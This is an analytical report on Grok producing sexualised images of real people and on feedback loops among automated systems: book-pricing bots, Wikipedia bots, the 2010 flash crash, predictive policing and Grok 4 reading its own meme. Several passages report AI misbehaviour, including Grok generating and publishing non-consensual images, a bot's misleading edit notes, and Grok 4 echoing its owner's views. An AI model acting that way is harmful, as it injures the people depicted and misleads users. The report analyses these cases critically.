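The company is right that the users did wrong. They chose the victims, and since 6 February 2026 it has been a crime in the United Kingdom even to request such an image of someone without consent. But the provider may also be at fault. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, argues that xAI removed standard safeguards to win users and that the weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". On this view, the abuse followed from the company's choice to release a tool that edits strangers' photographs and publishes the result.

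xAI had good reason to expect demand for this abuse, because specialised "nudify" services already had millions of users. X also knew about the general risk. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X had produced under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to look for dangers in their own services. In one report, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread a low risk. X did not assess Grok in any of them. According to internal documents, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had only two or three people for most of 2025.

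By 5 January, recognising the abuse no longer required foresight. AI Forensics published its findings that day, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X. X took four more days to restrict the feature to paying users. At CCDH's average rate, Grok would have posted about a million more sexualised images in that time.

The company's claim that users got around its safeguards fits only some of the images. Its statement concerns explicit pictures, and Grok did typically block nudity. But it would edit photographs to show people in revealing clothes, so users who wanted that had no safeguard to get around. Millions of images in under two weeks would be hard to explain if each had taken skill or persistence.

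Grok's own account also posted the pictures on X, often in reply to the person shown. Someone who uses a separate nudify app receives a picture and must then decide to post it. The New York Times found that Grok's output over a few days exceeded whole collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites, and the convenience of automatic posting probably helps explain why.

It is harder to say how much better other companies did. Wired found that people had also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make non-consensual sexualised images. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents three people whose childhood photos users allegedly altered with Grok, therefore overstates the difference when it alleges that every other major AI company used standard measures to prevent such images. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026)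 reports that the plaintiffs have since added another developer, Stability AI, to their lawsuit. Nobody has published a comparable count for Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, whose answers are normally private, so a low number of reports about them is weak evidence that their safeguards work.

Comparing Grok's output over time is more informative. The share of its images on X that showed people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under a tenth in roughly two weeks. Even if waning interest explains part of the fall, xAI evidently could block many of these requests, and it could have done so before the release. The users misused Grok, but the evidence also points to a design failure. The company's defence is stronger for the explicit images that people obtained by defeating a safeguard than for the much larger number of images that Grok made on request.

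The EU has written a similar test into law. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Those safeguards must allow for foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't avoid liability simply by showing that users broke its terms. For adults, however, the ban covers only "intimate parts" and sexually explicit activities. Many of the pictures from January showed people in revealing clothing, so they might fall outside it.

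### Investigations and lawsuits in late 2026

Almost a year after the images appeared, neither of the two main regulatory investigations has reached a decision. Ofcom opened its case against X on 12 January under the UK's Online Safety Act. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained that it could not investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service, because the Act generally covers what users share with one another or find through a search, but not what a chatbot creates for one person. Ofcom could therefore investigate images published on X, but the standalone service, which made the more explicit ones, was largely outside its powers.

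Ofcom then tested Grok on X using its own accounts in February and March, as Digital Policy Alert records. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and on handling complaints, after X closed a gap in its age checks for pornography. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator is still gathering evidence and plans another update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but must first issue provisional findings and let X respond. The UK's data protection regulator began a separate investigation of X and xAI in February, covering both how xAI developed Grok and how the companies deployed it.

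The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform, and whether X submitted a risk report before adding them. The case was still pending on 3 December. Vergnolle argues that the case will show whether platforms may leave a built-in product out of their risk assessments.

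In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and the former xAI on 23 November 2026 under consumer protection laws. Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety features and failed to disclose known risks. This approach lets the states largely avoid arguing about who committed the abuse, because a company can mislead customers about a safeguard no matter who bypasses it.

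So far, the parties to private lawsuits have fought largely over which court should hear them. Since November 2024, X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas, according to KQED. In July a New York judge declined to delay the transfer of one woman's case to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026). In late September a California judge refused to pause or move a proposed class action by other women, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

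In another class action, survivors of child sexual abuse allege that xAI trained Grok on real images and videos of their abuse, as CyberScoop reports in *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. If they can prove it, xAI could not answer that claim by blaming users for what they later requested.

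## What happens when automated systems react to one another?

Grok made sexualised images because people asked for them, but automated systems can also react to one another and produce results that nobody requested. Whether such a reaction grows or dies out depends largely on its loop gain, the factor that multiplies some quantity in each round of a feedback loop. The quantity grows if the gain is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Some loops run through the data that a system later learns from, but programs that respond directly to each other can complete a round in a day or a fraction of a second.

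### A $23.7 million book about flies

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, and the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. The next day, both new copies were priced at close to $2.8 million.

Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes watching the page until the pattern was clear. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times the price of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook reset its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The loop gain is the product of the two factors:

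0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%. The rule fits the prices closely. Bordeebook's copy reached $3,536,675.57 on the second day and peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. Applying the unrounded increase eight times to the first price gives a figure within $50 of the peak.

Eisen didn't see the start of the climb, but its length is easy to estimate. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. If the climb had also begun with bordeebook at $134.97, the number of rounds needed to reach the peak would be

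n = ln(23,698,655.93 / 134.97) / ln(1.268) ≈ 51

or about seven weeks at one round a day. A starting price half as high would add only three rounds. After ten rounds the book would have cost about $1,455, which is steep but not unheard of for a rare book, and after thirty it would have cost about $169,000.

Each rule makes some sense by itself. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if someone ordered the book, keeping the difference. Its excellent customer ratings meant it could charge more. If the rival's price had been fixed, either rule would have changed the price once and then stopped. Instead, prices grew exponentially because bordeebook's markup was much larger than profnath's discount. If profnath had undercut bordeebook by more than about 21%, the gain would have been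 below 1 and both prices would have drifted downwards.

Other common rules push prices down. *Robo-pricing gone wrong* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that sellers could use software to stay, for example, $1 below their rivals. If two sellers both did this, the price would fall by $2 a round until one reached its minimum, if either had set one.

The book's price probably hurt nobody, since there were 15 used copies for sale.

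### Do Wikipedia's bots really fight?

*Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) found that Wikipedia's bots can undo each other's work for years. The study covered 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. It counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, and treated reverts between bots as disagreement. Over the ten years, bots on the English edition reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while human editors reverted other humans an average of 3 times. Exchanges between bots were slower than those between people but more often mutual.

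The large number of reverts by bots partly reflects how much bots edit. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans' edits. A computer can find reverts in any language by checking whether two versions of a page are identical, but this doesn't show why an editor restored the old version.

In March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 edits that other bots had made to the English Wikipedia. It was deleting links to the same article in other languages, which were redundant because Wikipedia had started storing them in a central database, Wikidata. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, had applied for permission to remove the links, and a committee of volunteers had approved the job within two days. In a log, the deletions still look like the worst bot attack in the site's history.

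*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the case and repeats the earlier analysis on seven language editions, with data up to 2016. Addbot's work falls outside the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted it as conflict.

Geiger and Halfaker also looked into Xqbot and DarknessBot, two bots that the first team had mentioned to journalists. Both bots repair redirects, the pages that send a reader from an alternative title to the real article. In 2009 a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations", and Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot changed the redirect back. The bots were running the same code for the same purpose, so any disagreement was between the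 two people who had changed the title.

About 96% of the reverts between bots in articles involved redirects or links between languages. Of these 561,936 reverts, 93.9% drew no revert in return. To find likely fights, the researchers kept cases in which the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on a page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. They then removed known kinds of maintenance, which left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%. Their most cautious upper limit for the share of reverts that were fights was 4%.

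The 0.5% figure isn't a direct correction of the first study, because the two cover different years. About two-fifths of the reverts between bots in English articles date from 2013, when bots were clearing out old links, and that routine work lowers the share of reverts that were conflict. Geiger and Halfaker are long-standing Wikipedia editors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site, so they know the community well but may be inclined to think well of it. But they published their code and samples of the edits, and the examples are convincing, so most of what the first study counted was probably not conflict.

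Some bots did repeatedly undo each other's edits. Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote its links in a needlessly long form. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot's next update restored the long form. The two made 41 back-and-forth reverts from April 2010 to October 2012, before someone raised the problem and the developer fixed it. In July 2016 another pair, AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, reached 41 reverts on one article in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, and CyberBot II then broke the reference again. The two made 396 reverts across 15 articles. CyberBot II's automatic edit notes in the log misleadingly described its edits as "rescuing" sources.

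These loops had a gain of about 1, since each revert led to one more, so they could last for a long time without growing as the book's price did. The slower bot limited how quickly the bots reverted each other.

Tsvetkova and colleagues have only partly changed their view. In 2016 they already believed that the conflict they had observed had ended, because most of it involved bots that maintained links between languages, a job Wikidata had taken over. Yet Yasseri, one of the team, still writes in *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2025) that bots can contribute to "persistent conflicts" with people and other machines. This is true of a few pairs, but the revert counts are poor evidence that such conflicts are common.

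### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points from the previous day's close, then recovered most of the loss. The steepest part of the fall took minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated for almost five months. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of their report.

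Markets were already nervous about Greek debt that day. At 2:32 pm Eastern time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went.

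The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very rapidly and rarely holds much for long. They bought about 3,300 contracts and soon began selling them. Finding few other buyers, they traded with each other. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster. A simplified calculation shows when that becomes dangerous. If every contract the program sells leads other traders to exchange v contracts in the next minute, the program will sell another 0.09v contracts in response. This loop gain exceeds 1 when v is more than about 11. The real market was more complicated, and the regulators didn't calculate a gain. The program's designers had apparently taken volume as a sign of willing buyers, but much of that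 afternoon's volume was the same contracts changing hands.

By 2:45:28, offers to buy the E-Mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange where the contract trades, the price had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and started to rise.

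Individual shares had a separate crisis. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, had been buying the E-Mini and selling shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy shares had programmed their systems to pause after sudden price moves. During the pauses, staff had to work out whether the prices were real, and a significant number of firms withdrew. Orders to sell at the best price available were then filled by offers to buy that nobody had expected to use, some as low as a penny. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, but small investors had placed many of the orders filled at extreme prices.

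### What caused the crash?

In the regulators' account, the fund's program was the trigger. Their best evidence is an earlier sale by the same company, which used a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas the whole sale on 6 May took about 20 minutes. The comparison is imperfect because offers to buy the E-Mini had already fallen by more than half on 6 May before the sale began.

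A large sale can also disrupt a market without a feedback loop between programs. Kyle and Obizhaeva group the 2010 sale with older cases, such as large sell orders three days after the 1987 crash, when the futures market opened 20% lower.

But the size of the sale can't be the whole explanation. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 pm, and it sold the remaining 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. So it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The main difference seems to have been that more buyers were ready during the recovery.

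In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined whether high-frequency traders had behaved unusually. Using records of every E-Mini trade over four days, they compared second-by-second changes in prices with changes in these traders' holdings. The relationship was the same during the crash as on the three days before. High-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed a sale of 75,000. On this evidence, the fast traders' programs hadn't malfunctioned, but their usual behavior made things worse in the conditions of that day. The study supports the official account but isn't independent of it, since the regulators had drawn on an early version of the research.

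Other researchers put more weight on how fragmented the markets were. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others. If they stop, the seller can reach only buyers in the same market, and the price can drop suddenly. According to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, prices in different markets moved apart just before the crash, and the stocks where arbitrage broke down first were the first to crash. This timing suggests that the breakdown contributed to the crash, but stress in the market could have caused both. The fragmentation explanation fits well with the official one because it helps explain why one sale did so much damage.

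In 2015, the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a British trader, of helping to cause the crash. Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept. This practice, called spoofing, makes other traders think that many people want to sell. On the day of the crash, the program changed its orders over 81,000 times and completed trades for only 81 contracts, according to Hedgeweek. Its fake orders made up between 20% and 29% of all offers to sell. In a settlement described in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between offers to buy and sell, and agreed to pay more than $38 million.

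Sarao's orders probably made a fragile market somewhat worse, but they are unlikely to have been the main cause of the crash. Sarao admitted to manipulating the market on several days, and no similar crash happened on the others. The program's orders were also gone by 2:40 pm, about a minute before the steepest fall began.

James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that bad market data had worsened the crash by driving away traders who would otherwise have bought. The regulators agreed that uncertainty about data influenced traders, but did not think significant delays were the primary factor. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, concluded that "there was no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*). That is the most reasonable reading, since the nervous market, the badly chosen program and the disappearance of buyers each seem to have mattered, and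 nobody can test what would have happened without one of them.

### Chain reactions and runaway programs

Some automated failures spread quickly without a feedback loop. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House. Traders and trading programs reacted by selling, and American share prices fell sharply before recovering within minutes. INSEAD Knowledge lists the episode with the 2010 crash, but the mechanism was different because the selling did not produce another false message. Once people knew the report was false, that reason to sell was gone. Falling prices can still prompt further selling, so a one-way cascade can start a loop.

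Such cascades can also happen without modern software. In 2000 a fake press release cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The firm had installed new software on all but one of its servers. On the remaining server, a setting meant for the new software switched on an old function that Knight no longer used. The function was supposed to break a customer's order into small pieces and stop when it had traded enough shares. An earlier code change had disconnected the part that counted completed trades, so the function kept sending orders. The failure did not depend on a feedback loop or a false message, and better coordination with other firms' programs would not have prevented it.

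### What stops a loop?

The simplest protection is a price limit. Eisen noted that neither bookseller's software had a "sanity check". A maximum of $1,000 would have stopped the climb from $134.97 in the ninth round. This is a calculation rather than a test result, but it is hard to see how such a limit could fail. Setting a limit for a stock is much harder, because share prices sometimes fall sharply for good reasons, and a limit that is too tight would stop people from selling when they need to.

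Trading halts give people and programs time to adjust. The five-second pause in 2010 was an automatic safeguard against a loop caused by stop orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Many investors place these orders, and one investor's sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, triggering more sales. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software paused trading when such orders would have moved the E-Mini by more than 6 index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

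After the pause, the E-Mini rose by more than 40 points, even though the fund's program was still selling. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but this is only one event, and the low prices might have attracted buyers anyway.

The pauses that individual firms had built into their own systems had the opposite effect. Each was a sensible precaution for the firm, but when many firms stopped at the same time, hardly anyone was left to buy. A halt by an exchange avoids this problem because it stops the sellers too. The fall wasn't large enough to trigger the existing market-wide halts. Within weeks the SEC approved a rule that paused trading for five minutes in any large company's stock that had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

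In the 2012 study *Exchange Traded Funds Market Structure and the Flash Crash*, Madhavan expected the reforms to reduce such disruptions but did not rule out another crash with a different trigger. Sudden crashes have continued, including one in 2019.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market in which hundreds of trading agents made decisions copied from three language models. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash every time. The trading pause that American exchanges now use for large stocks did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline. Two other safeguards prevented the crash: an automatic order freeze that didn't wait for the language model, and fixed loss limits that the model couldn't override. The simulation shows that a trading pause can miss a fall it was meant to catch, but it can't show how likely such a crash is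 in real markets, which contain many other kinds of trader.

To get a bot approved on Wikipedia, its operator must describe a specific task to the Bot Approvals Group, a committee that includes programmers and other editors, and answer any objections. Administrators can block a bot that misbehaves. Tsvetkova and colleagues wrote that bot owners had no formal way to coordinate with each other. That overlooks the approval process, although the committee considers bots one at a time and can't foresee how every combination of bots will behave.

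In every real fight that Geiger and Halfaker examined, other editors had already noticed the problem and dealt with it. This is encouraging, but it shows more about how well editors fix bot conflicts than about how well Wikipedia prevents them. CyberBot II had approval, yet its bug caused hundreds of reverts, and Mathbot's dispute with FrescoBot lasted two and a half years. No one has compared Wikipedia with a similar site that lets bots run without permission, so the effect of approval is unknown.

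Wikipedia's policy also usually requires bots to wait ten seconds between edits, or five if they remove vandalism. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that this is one reason bots revert each other slowly, but they didn't test whether it prevents fights. A rate limit reduces how many rounds can happen before someone intervenes, so it is useful when somebody is watching, but it doesn't change the loop gain. At one round a second, the two booksellers' programs would have raised the price to $23.7 million in under a minute. They took about a day for each round, and the price still climbed for probably seven weeks before either seller noticed.

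## How do a system's decisions distort the data it uses next?

The two booksellers' programs responded directly to each other's prices. In other feedback loops, a system's decisions change the records it uses next. A police force sends patrols where its records show the most crime, the patrols record more crime there, and software uses the enlarged records to plan the next patrols. This loop is harder to notice because nobody records the crimes that officers would have found elsewhere.

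Software that forecasts crime for police is called predictive policing. The best-known American product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, which divided a city into squares 500 feet across and listed the riskiest ones for each shift. It borrowed a model of earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λ(t) is the predicted crime rate in a square at time t, μ is the square's long-run background rate, and the sum covers past crimes there, at times tᵢ. Each recorded crime raises the prediction immediately, and the effect fades at a rate set by ω. The number θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off. The formula doesn't use race or income, but a square with few recorded crimes gets a low prediction whether it is safe or has few patrols.

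How much this matters depends on how crimes get into the records. Crimes that officers discover themselves, such as drug possession, drive the loop because officers find them mostly in the places they visit. Residents report other crimes, such as burglaries, regardless of where officers patrol.

### Drawing balls from an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) simplified the problem to a town with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds red balls for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Ideally, each district's share of the patrols would come to match its share of the crime.

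Suppose the districts have equal crime rates and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The first draw is a coin toss. If the officer goes to A and finds a crime, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so A's chance of the next patrol rises to 2/3. Another crime found in A raises it to 3/4. The chance that the first four recorded crimes all come from the same district is

2 × (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5) = 40%

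If the officer had tossed a fair coin every day instead, it would have been 12.5%.

As the urn fills up, each new ball changes the split less, and A's share settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as an even one. If it starts with six red and four black, A ends up with 60% of the patrols on average, so an old imbalance in the records tends to last indefinitely even though the districts are identical.

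The result is different when crime rates are unequal. Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 20% of the time in B, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. Black balls then multiply twice as fast as red ones, so they quadruple each time the red balls double. The table shows this average growth, starting from ten balls of each colour.

| Day | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Share of patrols sent to B |
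|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 250 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| 1,050 | 40 | 160 | 80% |
| 5,850 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

The urn model reaches the correct split of patrols after about eight months and then overshoots it. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, however small the difference in crime rates (for example, 10% and 11%).

"Eventually" can be a very long time. By the same arithmetic as in the table, a town with rates of 10% and 11% would need about nine billion years of daily patrols before B got 90% of them. The proof is better read as showing which way the loop shifts patrols than as a forecast for any city. With larger differences and many more recorded crimes, the shift can matter within a few years. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded drug crime, letting old records gradually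 drop out. Over 1,000 simulated days, the urn moved towards sending every patrol to one district, which should have received 56.7% of patrols based on their estimates of actual drug use.

Adding crimes that residents report to the data weakens the feedback loop but doesn't remove it. In the town from the table, suppose reported and discovered crimes count equally and residents report crime in proportion to how much there is. A patrol in A then adds an average of 0.1 balls of each colour, while a patrol in B adds 0.05 red and 0.2 black. B eventually gets about 73% of the patrols instead of 67%. That error is modest, but the calculation makes the generous assumption that residents of both districts are equally willing to call the police.

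The proposed correction is to discard some of the discovered crimes before the software uses them, with a larger share discarded from districts that get more patrols. Say A gets 900 of 1,000 patrols. At the rates in the table, officers find 90 crimes in A and 20 in B, which makes A look far worse. Since A gets 90% of the patrols, the correction discards 90% of its discoveries and keeps nine. It discards 10% of B's and keeps 18. The ratio is now one to two, which matches the rates in the table.

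In simulations with PredPol's published algorithm, this filter brought the predictions close to the right ratio on average, but they still varied a lot from run to run. The filter can't help if officers search harder in one district than in the other, because it corrects only for how often they go to each district. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when recorded crimes don't reflect actual ones.

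### Oakland's drug records

The urn simulations reused data from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the study that made this feedback loop widely known. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crime, which is normally impossible because nobody has a full list of crimes. They chose drug offences because a national health survey covers drug use. They estimated how many drug users lived in each part of Oakland by applying the survey's results to a synthetic population that matched the city's residents.

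Drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Black residents would have had extra patrols sent to their neighbourhoods at about twice the rate that white residents did, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

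In that simulation, the algorithm was only repeating a pattern already in the records, much as a program tuned to past human decisions does, so the result involved no feedback. A second simulation added feedback by having officers find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them and including the extra crimes in the next day's data. The gap in predicted crime rates between targeted areas and other areas grew steadily wider than it had without the extra crimes. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation can't show how quickly the gap would grow in a real loop.

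PredPol objected that it didn't predict drug crime, precisely because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. That is a valid defense of the product. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* responds that Lum and Isaac chose drugs because the survey made a comparison possible, and that any police data will reflect where police look and who calls them. That is also true, but the size of the distortion probably varies a great deal by type of crime. Owners usually report stolen cars because they need a report for the insurance, while drug possession has no victim to report it.

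Which neighbourhoods suffer also depends on the city. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated policing in Baltimore and did not find the specific bias against Black neighbourhoods that Lum and Isaac had found in Oakland. In the simulation, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than ordinary hotspot policing, which concentrates patrols where past crimes cluster, but its bias grew faster in most scenarios.

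### What happened in real cities

Evidence from real police forces is more limited and mixed. The feedback loop requires officers to follow the predictions, and it isn't clear that they did. The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, obtained 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies from an unprotected server. The predictions fell most heavily on areas with more Black, Latino and poor residents. But in the 11 departments that supplied arrest records, arrests in an area were about as common on days without a prediction as on days with one.

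In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in 2018, and officials said those visits were coincidences. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 of the remaining predictions matched a reported crime. However, the vendor's website quoted a former Plainfield sergeant who described training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted squares. If the officials are right, the town wasted money on the software, but the predictions can't have distorted its records.

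Officers in three divisions of the Los Angeles police used an algorithm's crime predictions in a trial between 2011 and 2013. Each day they received a map drawn up by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and they didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested. There were about twice as many arrests in the squares marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but the algorithm's squares also had more crime, and the share of crimes that led to an arrest was similar or lower.

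PredPol's founders took part in this research, though random assignment makes the comparison fairly convincing. But the comparison was with human analysts, who may have had the same biases. It is also poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop, because arrests from both kinds of day went into the same police records, so a distortion that built up over months could have affected both maps. The trial covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which victims tend to report. Brantingham and colleagues warn that "pessimism may be warranted" if a force used arrests or discretionary crimes instead.

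*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), a study of an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people, comes closest to measuring the loop directly. In November 2019 the police added two types of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the squares on officers' maps. PredPol kept calculating the old squares but did not send them out. Jabri could therefore compare squares officers had been told to patrol with similar squares they would have been told to patrol under the old settings.

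Where officers received the squares, serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 squares, or nearly 30%. For these crimes the loop tends to correct itself, because patrols prevent crime, fewer crimes are recorded, and the software then moves the patrols elsewhere. But calls about gunshots rose by roughly 0.5 per 1,000 squares, perhaps because officers heard the shots or because residents were more willing to call with police nearby. The software used these calls as an input, so the rise is evidence of a link that could make a prediction confirm itself. Recorded traffic incidents may also have risen, but the jurisdiction did not use them to make predictions.

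Jabri also found that the patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. Arrests of white people for serious violent crime fell, while those of Black people did not. The study measures the effect of one round of predictions. Nobody has followed the whole loop in a real city over several years to see how distorted the records become.

British police have faced the same criticism. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that at least 33 UK forces had used predictive tools. It argued that biased stop-and-search records lead to more stops in the same communities, and that the records of those stops are then used in later predictions. The National Police Chiefs' Council replied that the public would expect forces to concentrate on the areas with the most reported crime, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. This defence is stronger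 for burglaries that victims report than for stop-and-search data, because officers decide whom to stop. The EU's AI Act bans some tools that predict crime by profiling individuals, but not those that predict where it will happen.

Standalone crime prediction has largely receded in the United States. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and SoundThinking took over PredPol's remaining customers at the end of 2023. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought the prediction code, but *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a US think tank, describes the company as including prediction in a wider set of products. That makes the feedback loop harder for outsiders to study, because there is no longer a separate list of predictions to compare with the records.

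### Applicants who never get a chance

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer learns how people work only if it hires them. Ensign and colleagues mention both as examples of this problem. Courts have it too, because they can observe reoffending only among people they release.

The missing outcomes make some mistakes last much longer than others. For example, a lender might reject anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 15%. If its model estimates the risk for recent immigrants at 20% when the true figure is 10%, the lender rejects all of them, gets no repayment data from them, and so the estimate never improves. If the model instead put a risky group at 5%, the lender would approve the loans, lose money and discover the mistake. Over time, a lender that retrains its model on its own loans will tend to correct the errors that favoured applicants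 and keep the ones that hurt them.

When a group's chance of approval is zero, collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because there are still no outcomes from that group to reweight. The correction from the urn model, which discards some of the records from a heavily patrolled district, fails for the same reason. It works only if the other district gets at least a few patrols.

The most direct remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen people whom the model would reject. If the model rejected 5,000 people in the group and the lender approved 100 of them at random, about ten would default. The lender could then conclude that the group's true risk was probably between 5% and 18%, so an estimate of 20% was too high. The lender loses money on the defaults, and the people who default are harmed too. The test is much harder to run in hiring, where each trial means paying someone for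 months.

A hiring tool retrained on the people it helped to hire has the same gap, because its data leaves out the people it rejected. No one knows how often this has harmed real applicants, because the evidence would have to come from people who were never hired.

### Systems that read their own output

The text a system publishes can also create a feedback loop. Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu outbreaks from what people searched for, predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac note that many people blame Google's search engine, which had begun to suggest flu-related searches to people who didn't have flu. On this account, Flu Trends then counted those searches as signs of illness.

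In July 2025, Grok's "MechaHitler" posts on X became a meme, which then misled xAI's new model, Grok 4. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found the meme and took its answer from there. If a user posted such an answer online, it could then turn up in a later search.

Replacing the model had not broken this loop because the name was stored on the web rather than in the model. xAI therefore changed the system prompt to tell Grok that, for questions about its own identity or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and that it should avoid searching. The company later added that this applied "even when asked". Grok 4 had also been answering questions about its opinions by looking up what Elon Musk or xAI had said, so xAI added a line telling it not to rely on the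 stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok".

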